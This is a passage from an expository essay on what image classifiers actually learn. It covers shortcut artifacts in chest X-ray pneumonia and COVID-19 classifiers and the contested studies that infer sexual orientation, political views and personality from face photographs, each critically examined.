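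This repeating pattern is a better candidate for a feature without a human concept than anything in the retina, but an artifact of processing would look the same. Researchers could tell the two apart by taking X-rays with the same view, detector and software for every patient, training a new network on them and checking whether the score drops sharply. Burns and colleagues have done part of this, and the score held up.

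If it survived the full test, the next step would be to isolate the pattern inside the network, confirm that changing it changes the prediction, and exaggerate it until people could see it. People often miss a pattern because it is too faint, which is a limit of eyesight rather than of concepts. Astronomers, for example, understand radio waves without being able to see them. If people could recognise the exaggerated pattern in new images, it would be a concept they had lacked but could learn, and it would only need a name.

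The third reading would gain real support if the pattern kept predicting race at new hospitals, but people still could not learn it and no combination of named measurements reproduced it. No study of either predictor has come close to that result. The result would also have to hold up after further attempts to teach the pattern, because a failed attempt shows only that particular teachers could not teach it with the methods they used.

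## Artifacts in chest radiograph classifiers for pneumonia and COVID-19

The pattern that reveals race in X-rays may come from the imaging equipment, and there is reason to suspect the same of any unexplained feature. Classifiers learn to use whatever predicts the label, including traces of hospital routine. A letter in the corner of an X-ray can be easier to learn than signs of disease, because it is sharp and looks much the same every time, while signs of disease are often faint and vary between patients. Researchers also gather images wherever they are available, so images of sick and healthy patients often come from different wards, machines or countries.

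Researchers usually call this result shortcut learning, a concept Geirhos and colleagues set out in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020). *A Bio-Inspired Framework for Reducing Appearance Bias Dominance and Framing Sensitivity* (Batchuluun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as a tendency to rely on decision rules that work on benchmark data but fail when conditions change. Chest X-rays are well suited to studying it because hospitals have released hundreds of thousands of them, and researchers can train a network on images from one hospital and test it on images from another.

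### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a hospital network in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2 percent of the Mount Sinai images, 1.2 percent of the NIH images and 1.0 percent of the Indiana images. Most Mount Sinai patients were too ill to travel to the radiology department. The software that labelled the Mount Sinai images also counted pneumonia whenever a radiologist mentioned it as a possibility.

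The table gives the AUROC of networks trained on each source. All the test images were new to the networks.

| Training images | Same source | The other large hospital | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.931 | – | 0.815 |

The networks trained at one hospital did significantly worse at the other large hospital. Their lower scores in Indiana could be due to chance, since only 39 images there showed pneumonia.

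Most of the apparent improvement from pooling the data, which gave a score of 0.931, came from the mixture of hospitals. The pooled network scored 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone, about the same as the networks trained at a single hospital. More than nine in ten of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about eight in ten of the others came from the NIH. Zech and colleagues calculated that ranking every Mount Sinai image above every NIH image, without looking at any lungs, would score 0.861. The pooled network's 0.815 in Indiana was close to its score within Mount Sinai, so the drop from 0.931 mainly reflects how much the hospital shortcut had inflated the first score.

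Another network correctly identified the hospital source of 99.95 percent of NIH images, 99.98 percent of Mount Sinai images and 95.6 percent of Indiana images. Laterality markers, the metal tokens that technicians use to label the patient's left or right side, were especially influential, but the network could also identify the hospital without them. On average, 36 of the 49 regions of an NIH image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 percent certainty. The signal for race is spread across X-rays in a similar way.

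A network distinguished radiographs taken in Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its inpatient wards, with no errors in 6,254 images. The department and the wards used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images with inverted colours, so that air looked white. Zech and colleagues noticed this only when they went through the images by hand. Since pneumonia was more common on the wards, a network trained only on this hospital's images could have used the difference as a shortcut for predicting pneumonia.

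To test whether unequal rates of disease encourage shortcuts, the researchers assembled five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each large hospital. In every set, 5 percent of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUROC at both hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
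| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The better the hospital predicted pneumonia, the higher the networks scored on new images from the same two hospitals. This is stronger evidence than a fall in score at a new hospital, which could have many causes, because the researchers changed only how the cases were divided. The decline in Indiana is less certain because the 95 percent confidence interval for the first row (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the one for the balanced set (0.645 to 0.819).

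### COVID-19 images from separate sources

In 2020 many teams reported networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2021) pointed out that these teams often took all their positive images from one source and all their negative images from another, so any difference between the sources coincided exactly with the diagnosis.

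The researchers rebuilt such a data set. The positive images came from a public collection of 408 X-rays gathered from websites and figures in scientific papers. The negative images were 112,120 X-rays from the NIH. For comparison, the researchers assembled a second data set from the Valencia region of Spain, where the sources were more alike. It contained 1,596 positive images from several hospitals and 96,270 negative images taken at one hospital over a different period.

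In the preprint, DeGrave and colleagues report that the network trained on the first data set had an AUROC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources. On the Spanish images its AUROC was 0.76, so it lost about half of its advantage over chance. A network trained on the Spanish images had the same problem, even though those images came from a single region. Its AUROC fell from 0.995 to 0.70 on the first data set.

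A fall like this doesn't prove that a network used a shortcut. Many of the images from scientific papers probably showed unusually clear cases, so the networks might have learned real signs of disease that were rarer in the Spanish images. DeGrave and colleagues therefore counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen evidence of COVID-19 in it. The gap remained, and it also remained when they used simpler models.

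The classifiers' attribution maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted laterality markers, arrows drawn on the published images, the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19 in those places, although they do reflect how the patient stood and which way the beam passed through the chest.

DeGrave and colleagues next trained generative networks to turn negative X-rays into convincing positive ones, and vice versa. The generated images had cloudier or clearer lungs, a real sign of whether the disease is present, but their markers and the brightness at their borders also changed. Because the generators learned from the X-rays, not the classifiers, these changes showed which features a classifier could use but not whether it used them. The researchers then gave the altered images to the classifiers, which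 reliably assigned them to the opposite class.

The last step was to edit images by hand. In one pair of X-rays, swapping the laterality markers raised the negative image's predicted odds of COVID-19 from about one in a million to roughly even. The same swap cut the positive image's odds by a factor of nearly 280. Moving the shoulders of a negative image into its top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images, multiplied its odds by more than 600. At most four of 1,000 random patches of the same size had as large an effect. These edits show directly that the classifiers responded to these features, although the figures come from single examples. Janizek told the Allen School, his department at the University of Washington, that a network may seem to behave well on a handful of X-rays and its problems may become clear only over many.

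### Why an external test can miss a shortcut

An external test exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut stops working at the new hospital. Suppose that a network ignores the lungs and treats a front view, which is common when patients are too ill to stand, as its only sign of COVID-19. Let *a* be the share of COVID-19 patients whose X-rays were taken from the front, and *b* the share of other patients. The network ranks a pair correctly when only the COVID-19 patient has the front view, and wrongly when only the other patient has it. All other pairs are ties, which count as half:

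AUROC = *a*(1 − *b*) + ½[*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)] = ½ + (*a* − *b*)/2

The same network would then get very different scores at different hospitals:

| Hospital | *a* | *b* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the network trained | 80% | 20% | 0.80 |
| New hospital with similar habits | 75% | 25% | 0.75 |
| New hospital that takes every X-ray from the front | 100% | 100% | 0.50 |
| New hospital with the opposite habits | 40% | 60% | 0.40 |

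Researchers who tested the network only at the second hospital would see a small drop and might conclude that it recognises the disease. Testing at ten more hospitals with the same imaging practices would make them more confident in this mistaken conclusion. They could expose the shortcut by comparing only patients with the same view, because the score would then be 0.50 at every hospital, but they would have to suspect the view before they thought to run this test.

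In the Spanish images, front views made up 58.1 percent of the positive images and 4.7 percent of the negative ones, so by this formula the view alone would score 0.77. But the view can't explain the 0.76 scored by the network trained on the first data set. In that data set, front views were less common in the source of positive images (26 percent) than in the source of negative images (40 percent), so a network that had learned to rely on the view would have scored below chance on the Spanish images.

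Other cues could have worked on both data sets. DeGrave and colleagues report that patient position differed in the same way in both. Networks they trained to predict a patient's sex or the direction of the beam kept an AUROC of at least 0.949 on the other data set, so a COVID-19 classifier could use either cue at a new hospital. They conclude that only a minority of their classifiers' performance came from genuine signs of disease. This follows if even a little of the half that survived the external test came from spurious cues, but they did not measure how much did.

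Signs of treatment give classifiers a shortcut at nearly every hospital. Doctors treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on X-rays. *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (2026) cites an earlier study of a network that detected pneumothorax with an AUROC of 0.940 in images with drains and 0.770 in images without them. Zech and colleagues warn that such a network could miss patients who arrive at an emergency department with an untreated pneumothorax, the patients who most need the diagnosis.

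A shortcut can also point to the wrong diagnosis at a new hospital, as in the last row of the table. Ben Ahmed, Goldgof and colleagues (2021), in *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained a network to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia. They cropped the images to the lungs to reduce the influence of letters and arrows near the edges. The network scored 1.00 on new images from the sources it had trained on and 0.38 on images from other sources. A score that far below chance suggests that the network relied on some difference between the training sources whose association with the diagnosis was reversed in the other sources.

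### Contrast and sharpness

Cropping cannot remove every shortcut, because the X-ray machine affects the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) studied contrast and sharpness, which vary with the equipment, its settings and the image-processing software. These shortcuts are hard to remove because signs of disease also appear as differences in brightness and fine detail.

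The researchers built networks, which they call detectives, each meant to recognise only one such difference. They took 46,894 X-rays with no sign of disease, divided them at random into two groups and changed the contrast or sharpness of one group, so a network could tell the groups apart only by detecting that change. They then tested each detective on COVID-19 images from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where the positive and negative patients came from the same hospitals in the same months. To pass, a detective had to score close to 0.5 on the original images and close to 1 after the researchers altered the contrast or sharpness of one class.

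Zhang and colleagues applied the detectives to COVIDx, a popular public collection. The sharpness detective separated COVID-19 patients from the others with an AUROC of 0.84, and the contrast detective scored 0.81, although neither was trained with any information about the disease. On three collections that medical professionals had assembled, the scores were between 0.45 and 0.56.

A classifier trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on images from that collection but 0.57 to 0.61 elsewhere, so the higher score was a misleading guide to how well it would work on other images. A classifier trained on the Henry Ford images scored 0.78 on that collection and 0.75 to 0.79 elsewhere. The two collections probably differ in more than contrast and sharpness, so those differences may not explain the whole gap.

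### Diet from knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) showed how easily a network can predict something absurd. According to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*, they trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative to predict whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. Dartmouth Health, which led the study, describes the accuracy as surprising, while *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* calls it moderate and adds that spurious saliency maps accompanied the predictions.

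The networks may have found these patterns by using other information in the X-rays, rather than by luck. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn to predict the year of an X-ray. In a companion paper, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that patients and their outcomes varied considerably between the participating clinical centres, so recognising the centre could help a network predict an outcome. Diet may also vary between centres and with a patient's age, sex and weight, some of which a knee X-ray may reveal.

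Nobody mistook this result for a discovery about knees, because the idea was obviously silly. If the networks had predicted a disease with the same accuracy, the result might have looked like a new medical sign. When an opaque model predicts something plausible, such as a person's sex from a retinal image, researchers have no such warning and have to look for artifacts deliberately.

### Remedies tested in 2025 and 2026

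Recent research has tried to stop networks from using shortcuts, or at least to limit the damage. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) addresses a pneumothorax classifier that is overconfident in one group of patients, such as those with drains, and underconfident in the other. Its method adjusts the predicted probabilities separately for each group, as if the disease were equally common in both. In two sets of experiments on chest drains, it outperformed all the alternatives by what the paper calls large margins. But the shortcut defines the groups, so researchers must identify it before they can use the method.

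*RoentMod* (2025) presents a tool that makes before-and-after images from real chest X-rays. The paper proposes that a network trained on many diagnoses at once learns another kind of shortcut, using signs of one condition to predict a second that often accompanies it. Its results indicate that leading classifiers may do this.

Batchuluun and colleagues penalise a classifier during training when its heat map emphasises the background more than the lungs. Their method also blurs the lungs, shuffles pieces of them or halves their brightness, and penalises the classifier if one of these changes affects the output much more than the others. The F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive predictions that are correct, rose from 0.899 to 0.931.

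That figure is weak evidence that the shortcuts are gone. The test images came from the same pooled collection as the training images, so a shortcut that distinguishes the sources would have helped on both. The researchers also say they enlarged the smaller classes with altered copies of existing images before splitting the data. Unless they kept each X-ray and its copies in the same set, versions of the same X-ray could have appeared in both training and testing.

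*Mask of Truth* compared classifiers' scores on medical images with different parts covered. The comparison gave strong evidence of shortcuts in chest X-rays, but revealed nothing unusual in retinal photographs used to detect glaucoma, an eye disease. The paper warns that a model can focus on the correct region and still use the wrong feature there, so directing a classifier towards the lungs does not rule out shortcuts.

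Improving the data has more support than any of these techniques. Janizek told Physics World that changing a network's architecture had little effect, while changing and improving the data had a considerable effect. He and DeGrave recommend that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative images, as the Henry Ford hospitals did. Developers who start from a large pretrained model can't always arrange this, and *SHORTKIT-ML* warns that a shortcut in such a model can spread to many of the tools built on it.

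### Artifacts as translated features

Most of these artifacts have ordinary names: a metal marker, an arrow, shoulder position, a drain, inverted colours, contrast. People can also translate them fully, for example as "In this collection, COVID-19 patients have their shoulders closer to the top of the image." A feature can be both an artifact and a familiar concept, because "artifact" describes why it is predictive, while "familiar" and "new" describe how people can express it.

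These cases support the view that networks mostly use concepts people already have. But the researchers who published the first COVID-19 classifiers overlooked features that take no expertise to see. This is discouraging, because it suggests an auditor might understand every feature of a system and still not check the one that mattered.

The objection that researchers catch only the artifacts they can name is partly right. Zhang and colleagues' detectives detect only differences that someone already suspects. Ben Ahmed and colleagues cropped away the obvious cues and still found strong signs of an artifact, but their heat maps were inconclusive and they could not identify it. Zech and colleagues could name the metal tokens, but most other image regions also revealed the hospital, and they could only suggest image processing or compression as a possible reason.

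However, those last two examples show that researchers can detect an artifact without naming it. A score of 0.38 on outside data was enough to signal a problem. Researchers can also weaken an unnamed shortcut by balancing the rate of disease between hospitals, and doing so left no detectable gap in performance between the familiar hospitals and Indiana. An artifact often goes unnamed only because nobody has looked for it. For example, anyone who opened the Mount Sinai images could see that the colours were inverted.

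The artifacts most likely to go unnoticed are those that people can't name and that predict the disease at every hospital. A chest drain is a useful cue at almost every hospital, but people caught it because a tube is easy to see. If the treatment had left a faint change in lung texture instead, a network could have used it, passed every external test and seemed to have discovered an early sign of the disease. We can't tell from the known cases how common such artifacts are. Researchers could rule out those that come from the equipment by assigning patients to machines and views at random, which would break the link between equipment and disease even if no one could name the cue. Random assignment wouldn't remove traces of treatment, so to exclude those, researchers would need X-rays taken before treatment began.

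## The dispute over inferring sexual orientation and personality from faces

Networks that infer private traits from photographs of faces have caused a longer dispute than networks that detect pneumonia from X-rays, where nobody defends a metal marker as a sign of disease once it has been pointed out. The main researchers on both sides accept that the face networks can do better than chance, but they disagree about which features the networks use.

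The best-known example ranks people by how likely they are to be gay, using photos of their faces. Its creators attributed its success to hormones before birth, while critics attributed it to make-up, glasses and camera angle. Both explanations translate the predictor into familiar concepts, so the problem is choosing between them.

### Dating photographs and prenatal hormones

*Deep neural networks are more accurate than humans at detecting sexual orientation* (Wang and Kosinski, 2018) used photographs from an American dating website. According to KQED, the researchers started with 130,741 photographs and kept the 35,326 that showed a single face clearly enough, which came from 14,776 people. Everyone in the sample was white, and the sample was split evenly between men and women and between gay and straight people.

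Wang and Kosinski used VGG-Face, an existing network trained to recognise the same person in different photographs. VGG-Face converts a face into 4,096 numbers (Leuner, 2019, *A Replication Study*). They compressed these numbers and fitted a logistic regression to them, separately for men and women. The table gives the AUROC of this classifier and of people who judged the same photographs.

| | Men | Women |
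|---|---|---|
| Classifier, one photograph per person | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Classifier, five photographs per person | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Human judges | 0.61 | 0.54 |

A second model received only the positions of points on the face, such as the corners of the eyes. With five photographs per person, it scored 0.85 for men and 0.70 for women. Using only the outline of the face, it scored 0.75 and 0.63. People can't easily change the outline of their face, so Wang and Kosinski thought grooming was unlikely to explain the result.

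They also averaged the faces that the classifier ranked as most and least likely to be gay. In these composites, gay men had narrower jaws, longer noses and larger foreheads than straight men, while lesbians had larger jaws and smaller foreheads than straight women. The researchers called these faces gender-atypical and linked them to the prenatal hormone theory. The theory holds that gay men were exposed to less male hormone in the womb than straight men, and lesbians to more than straight women, and that this exposure affected both their faces and their sexual preference.

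The Conversation's *Gay-identifying AI tells us more about stereotypes than the origins of sexuality* quotes Kosinski and Wang as claiming "strong support" for the theory. In notes they last updated in 2022, they make a weaker claim, that agreement with the theory does not prove it but does make their classifier more credible.

Even this weaker claim has a problem, because the average faces also differed in style. Kosinski and Wang report that lesbians wore less eye make-up and less revealing clothes than straight women, that gay men had less facial hair than straight men, and that straight men and lesbians tended to wear baseball caps. These differences are gender-atypical too, so a network that relied only on style could have produced the pattern the theory predicts.

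### Make-up, glasses and camera angle

In *Do algorithms reveal sexual orientation or just expose our stereotypes?*, Google researchers Agüera y Arcas and Mitchell and Princeton psychologist Todorov argued that the explanation was style. They asked 8,000 Americans 77 yes-or-no questions about their appearance and habits, plus questions about gender and orientation. Lesbians wore eyeshadow much less often than straight women. Gay men and women wore glasses more often than straight people, and more of them liked how they looked in glasses. Men attracted only to women were 35 percent more likely than men attracted to men to have a beard, goatee or moustache. Among men under 31, the difference was 75 percent.

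The survey results also support simpler explanations for two differences that Wang and Kosinski had tentatively attributed to hormones. Straight men had darker skin in the average faces, but they were also 29 percent more likely to work outdoors. Gay men had fainter beards, but gay men in their forties reported as much facial hair as straight men did, which suggests the difference is due to fashion rather than biology.

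Agüera y Arcas and colleagues then used the survey answers to guess which of two women was a lesbian. Guesses based on eyeshadow alone were right for 63 percent of pairs. A linear classifier using answers to seven questions about such things as make-up, hair length and outdoor work was right for 70 percent, almost the same as the network's 71 percent from one photograph. Guesses based on height, one of the few biological differences in the survey, were right for only 51 percent.

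These figures show that style carries enough information to match the network's score for women, but not that the network used it, just as distance and slip could match the aftershock network even if it computed something else. The seven answers came from a survey, not from the dating photographs, and the critics give no corresponding figure for men, for whom the network scored 0.81.

The critics attributed the differences in face shape to camera angle. A photograph taken from slightly below enlarges the chin, shortens the nose and shrinks the forehead, so straight men would appear to have more masculine faces if they tended to hold the phone low. Nostrils were more visible in the average faces of straight men and lesbians, as expected if they were photographed from lower angles. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also cite Tom White, a researcher in New Zealand who tested VGG-Face on photographs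 with different poses and expressions. Using VGG-Face's output, one classifier distinguished happy from neutral faces 92 percent of the time, and another identified faces turned to the right with no errors in 576 images.

### Replications of the prediction

Leuner repeated the study for a master's thesis at the University of Pretoria, using 20,910 photographs of 10,372 people from many countries. He also trained a model on faces blurred into a five-by-five grid of coloured squares, which removed the shape of the eyes, nose and mouth. The table gives the scores for one photograph per person.

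| Information given to the model | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Cropped photograph, through VGG-Face | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Positions of points on the face | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 25 coloured squares | 0.63 | 0.72 |

The coloured squares predicted sexual orientation as well as the positions of facial features did. Brightness differed between gay and straight people of both sexes, and Leuner lists make-up, lighting, photo editing and biology among the possible reasons. He trained a separate model on the squares, so the result shows that colour was informative but not that the VGG-Face classifier relied on it.

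Leuner confirmed that prediction was possible, but some of his results differed from Wang and Kosinski's. His networks were more accurate for women than for men, the reverse of the original finding. In the original study, the outline of the face predicted orientation at least as well as any other part. In Leuner's, it was the worst or tied for worst, and the eyes were the best. If hormones shaped the outline of gay people's faces in the same way everywhere, the outline should have been useful in both studies. However, the samples differed in age and ethnicity, and Leuner's included some transgender women, which he thinks could have made the women easier to classify.

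Leuner's sources create a more serious difficulty. He downloaded all his photographs of straight people from one general dating site, but about nine in ten of his photographs of gay people from two other sites, one only for gay men and one only for gay women. This is close to the design that misled the first COVID-19 researchers, who took their positive and negative images from different places. If the final sample had the same proportions, a network that recognised the site every time would have scored about 0.95. The actual scores were much lower, so the networks can't have recognised the site reliably. But even a weak trace of the site, such as the way it compressed its images, could have supplied some of the signal.

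Other tests rule out a few cues as complete explanations. When half the men in each group had facial hair, the score for men fell only from 0.68 to 0.67, and balancing the groups for glasses had about the same effect. Leuner could not repeat the glasses test for women, because only 4 percent of straight women wore them, compared with 20 percent of gay women. Based on those percentages, glasses alone would score 0.58 for women. He did not test make-up.

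Camera angle also seems too weak to be the whole explanation. The correlation between orientation and the upward or downward angle of the face was 0.10 for women and 0.03 for men. If the angles follow bell curves, these correlations correspond to AUROCs of about 0.56 and 0.52, well below the scores from facial points. But Leuner had already excluded photographs with an angle above ten degrees, so angle may have mattered more in the original study.

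In his most direct test, Leuner used three pairs of portraits in which the critics had photographed themselves with different glasses, facial hair, make-up and camera angles. All three of his models gave both portraits in each pair the same label. He calculated a 1 in 512 probability of this happening by chance, but that assumes the models are independent of one another and label each portrait as if by a coin toss. A model that relied on lighting or background would also give consistent labels, because these hardly changed within each pair. A model's estimate could also fall from 90 to 60 percent without changing the label. The test therefore provides little evidence about how style affects the models, especially with only six portraits of three people.

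In *Presentation in Self-Posted Facial Images Can Expose Sexual Orientation* (2022), Dawei Wang covered more and more of each dating photograph until only a thin border of background remained. A classifier still predicted sexual orientation significantly better than chance. Another classifier also did so using only three numbers, the brightness of the red, green and blue in the image. This shows that at least some of the information about sexual orientation in such photographs lies outside the face.

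Kosinski and Wang list Dawei Wang's paper and Leuner's as successful replications. That is fair as far as the prediction goes, but Dawei Wang attributes the result to people of different orientations presenting themselves differently on the website, which is close to what the critics had proposed. The data file shared from the original study warned that results might be "minimally different" from the published ones. Gelman, in *Gayface Data Replicability Problems*, discusses results from that data that seemed to differ by more than that, but he adds that he doesn't know the full story.

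### Kosinski and Wang's replies to the critics

Kosinski and Wang agree that gay and straight people groom themselves differently, but maintain that their faces also differ in shape. They make four main arguments against the idea that the classifier relied on superficial cues.

Wang and Kosinski point out that their classifier was about as accurate on Facebook photographs. The result is therefore unlikely to come from something peculiar to the dating site, but people choose their Facebook pictures too. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues cite an early study based on social media in which people identified gay men correctly about 58 percent of the time. Accuracy dropped to 52 percent with Facebook photographs that the men's friends had posted.

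Kosinski and Wang also argue that VGG-Face concentrates on fixed features, because its developers trained it to recognise a person across different pictures. White's results weaken this argument, since smiles and poses remained easy to recover from the network's output. Kosinski and Wang cite heat maps as showing that the classifier relied on the face rather than the background, but it could still have used make-up, glasses and beards, which are on the face.

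Their argument from the outline of the face is stronger, because make-up cannot change the position of the jaw. But a beard might hide the jaw, and the camera angle or a smile can shift its apparent position in a photograph. The different ranking in Leuner's study also makes the outline a less dependable clue than it first seemed.

Their last argument is that human judges did no better with the dating photographs than judges in earlier studies had done with carefully standardised ones, so the dating photographs can't have been especially revealing, at least to people. The critics, however, cite several earlier studies in which people did no better than chance under controlled conditions. *Democrats and Republicans Can Be Differentiated from Their Faces* supports Kosinski and Wang on this point, stating that people perceive sexual orientation accurately from faces, though less accurately than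 age, race or sex. But even if the dating photographs didn't help people, they might have helped the classifier, since it clearly outperformed the human judges.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

The evidence rules out luck, and a single cue is unlikely to explain the whole result. The evidence doesn't show how much of the signal comes from style, from lighting and editing, and from the face itself, or whether any difference in the face has a biological cause.

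Researchers could find out by recruiting gay and straight volunteers in the same way and photographing them under identical conditions, with a neutral expression and without make-up, glasses or facial hair. They would have to train a new classifier on these photographs, because an old one might fail simply because the pictures looked unfamiliar. To find out what the existing classifier responds to, they could photograph the same people again and change one thing at a time. The explanations predict different results:

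| Main cue | New classifier on standardised photographs | Existing classifier after new make-up or glasses | Existing classifier after a change of camera angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style | Near chance | Large change | Small change |
| Camera angle | Near chance | Small change | Large change |
| Lighting, editing or website | Near chance | Small change | Small change |
| Fixed shape of the face | Well above chance | Small change | Small change |

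Several rows could be partly true, and the sizes of the changes would then show how much each cue contributes. The last two columns are a controlled version of Leuner's test with the six portraits. They should record the classifier's estimates instead of its labels.

Even a high score on standardised photographs would not establish the hormone explanation. Genes, weight and age also affect the shape of a face, and any of them might differ between the groups. Supporters of the theory would need to measure prenatal hormone exposure and show that it predicts both adult orientation and the facial differences the classifier uses.

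### Political orientation

*Facial recognition technology can expose political orientation from naturalistic facial images* (Kosinski, 2021) applied the same approach to 1,085,795 people in the United States, Canada and the United Kingdom. The algorithm correctly told the liberal from the conservative in 72 percent of pairs, compared with 55 percent for people and 66 percent for a 100-item personality questionnaire. It was still right 69 percent of the time when Kosinski controlled for age, gender and ethnicity, so these traits explained only a little of its accuracy.

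These photographs also came from Facebook and dating websites, so the same rival explanations apply. *Using deep learning to predict ideology from facial photographs* notes that Kosinski aimed to demonstrate a threat to privacy, and that further research was needed, partly to confirm that the faces themselves were relevant.

Kosinski later ran an experiment close to the first part of the one described above. In *Facial recognition technology and human raters can predict political orientation from images of expressionless faces* (2024), Kosinski, Khambatta and Wang photographed 591 people in a laboratory, with neutral expressions and controls on how they presented themselves. After the researchers removed the effects of age, gender and ethnicity, the algorithm's predictions correlated at 0.22 with the participants' political views. The correlation for human raters was 0.21.

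This is some evidence that a signal remains without make-up or a flattering camera angle, but the signal is weak. A correlation of 0.22 accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in political views. If the scores follow a bell curve and we split people into a liberal half and a conservative half, the algorithm would rank about 60 percent of liberal-conservative pairs correctly, compared with 69 percent for self-posted photographs. It also lost nearly all its advantage over people. This suggests that much of the information it had used in ordinary photographs did not come from fixed facial features, although the two studies differed in more than the type of photograph.

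### Personality and pay

Psychologists often describe personality with the Big Five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. For *Assessing the Big Five personality traits using real-life static facial images* (2020), Kachur, Osin and colleagues collected 31,367 photographs from 12,447 volunteers who had filled in a personality questionnaire. Their neural networks predicted all five traits better than chance for both men and women. The average correlation between the predicted and reported scores was 0.24, and the highest was 0.36, for conscientiousness in men. The researchers' affiliations included two companies.

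In *AI Personality Extraction from Faces*, Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues (2025) computed personality scores, which they call the "Photo Big 5", from the LinkedIn pictures of 96,000 MBA graduates. The scores predicted graduates' pay, seniority and job changes, and the rank of their business school. The 2026 version of *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* describes the scores' predictive power as comparable to that of race, attractiveness and educational background, and reports that people earned more when their traits suited their occupation.

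The name "Photo Big 5" implies that the scores are known to measure the Big Five personality traits. The algorithm that produces them came from Kachur and colleagues' paper, according to Briefly's *AI face analysis used to predict MBA pay, researchers claim*. If it performs on LinkedIn pictures as it did on the original volunteers, an average correlation of 0.24 means that about 94 percent of the variation in a photo score is unrelated to the trait it is named after. That variation could reflect attractiveness, a smile, expensive clothes or a professional photographer, and any of these might be linked to pay.

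Suppose that conscientiousness has a correlation of 0.20 with pay, and that the photo score is related to pay only because it partly measures conscientiousness. Since the score's correlation with conscientiousness is 0.24, its correlation with pay would be 0.24 × 0.20, or about 0.05. A noticeably higher figure would mean that the score was predicting pay in some other way. Researchers could test this by giving a personality questionnaire to some of the same graduates and checking whether the photo score still predicted pay among people with equal questionnaire scores.

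Knowledge at Wharton's *Can Your Face Predict Your Salary?* lists genes, hormones, how other people treat a person, and how people present themselves in photographs among the possible links between faces and personality. These are also the competing explanations in the dispute over sexual orientation, and a correlation with salary doesn't help to distinguish between them. Briefly also reports that Kachur and colleagues' study is among about two dozen papers that critics have cited as "ML-laundered".

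### What the scores mean for one person

The classifier's 91 percent accuracy is an AUROC, which means that when given one gay man and one straight man, it identifies which is gay 91 percent of the time. Such pairs are rare outside the study because most men are straight. Newspaper readers could easily misread the figure as meaning that the classifier is right about 91 of every 100 men.

Suppose that a classifier correctly flags 80 percent of gay people (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 80 percent of straight people (its specificity), and that 5 percent of the population is gay. Among 1,000 people, it will flag 40 of the 50 who are gay and 190 of the 950 who are straight:

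share of flagged people who are gay = 40 / (40 + 190) ≈ 17%

About five out of six people the classifier flags are therefore straight. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, its AUROC would be about 0.88, which is between Wang and Kosinski's results for men with one photograph and with five. By the same reasoning, about 13 percent of the men flagged from a single photograph would be gay.

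Setting a stricter threshold raises the share of selected men who are gay. Kosinski and Wang give their own example of 1,000 men, 70 of them gay, with five photographs of each. Among the 100 men with the highest scores, 47 were gay. Among the top ten, nine were, but that list misses the other 61 gay men. Kosinski and Wang also answer the objection that calling everyone straight would be right 93 percent of the time, more often than their classifier. They reply that this rule identifies no gay men, while the classifier's top 100 contains nearly seven times as many as a random 100 would.

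Gelman, Mattson and Simpson (2018), in *Gaydar and the Fallacy of Decontextualized Measurement*, object to measuring sexual orientation apart from its social setting. According to Leuner, they also criticised using only two categories and proposed a third for cases where the classifier is unsure.

### Objections to the research

Two American gay rights organisations, the Human Rights Campaign and GLAAD, called the original study "junk science". Others thought it would be dangerous even if it were wrong. Leuner cites Todorov's argument that discussing whether such traits can be read from faces might encourage repressive governments to try. Leuner counts at least eight countries that punish homosexuality with death, where being wrongly classified as gay could be as harmful as being correctly classified.

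Kosinski and Wang reply that they built no new tool and used software and photographs that anyone could obtain. Stanford's review board approved the study, and the two felt that gay people and lawmakers needed to know about a risk that companies and governments already understood. They add that the risk remains even if the classifier detects only grooming, because people make many grooming choices unconsciously. Agüera y Arcas and colleagues share the concern about privacy but see the danger in mass surveillance, with or without AI.

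Correctly translating what a classifier relies on still matters for people who want to protect their privacy. Someone who knew that it relied on glasses could take them off. But Dawei Wang found that masking and blurring photographs did not reliably hide a person's orientation, and concluded that companies and governments should be responsible for protecting privacy.

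## When an extracted feature counts as a new concept

Both sides in the dispute over faces explain the classifier with familiar concepts, so neither claims to have found a new one. The question is harder for features such as the two-part receptive field and the tumour fat feature. To call such a feature a new concept is to claim that it belongs to the phenomenon and not to the way people collected the data, that people lacked a brief way to express it, and that once they have it, they can use it as they use other concepts. Evidence for one of these claims may be irrelevant to the other two.

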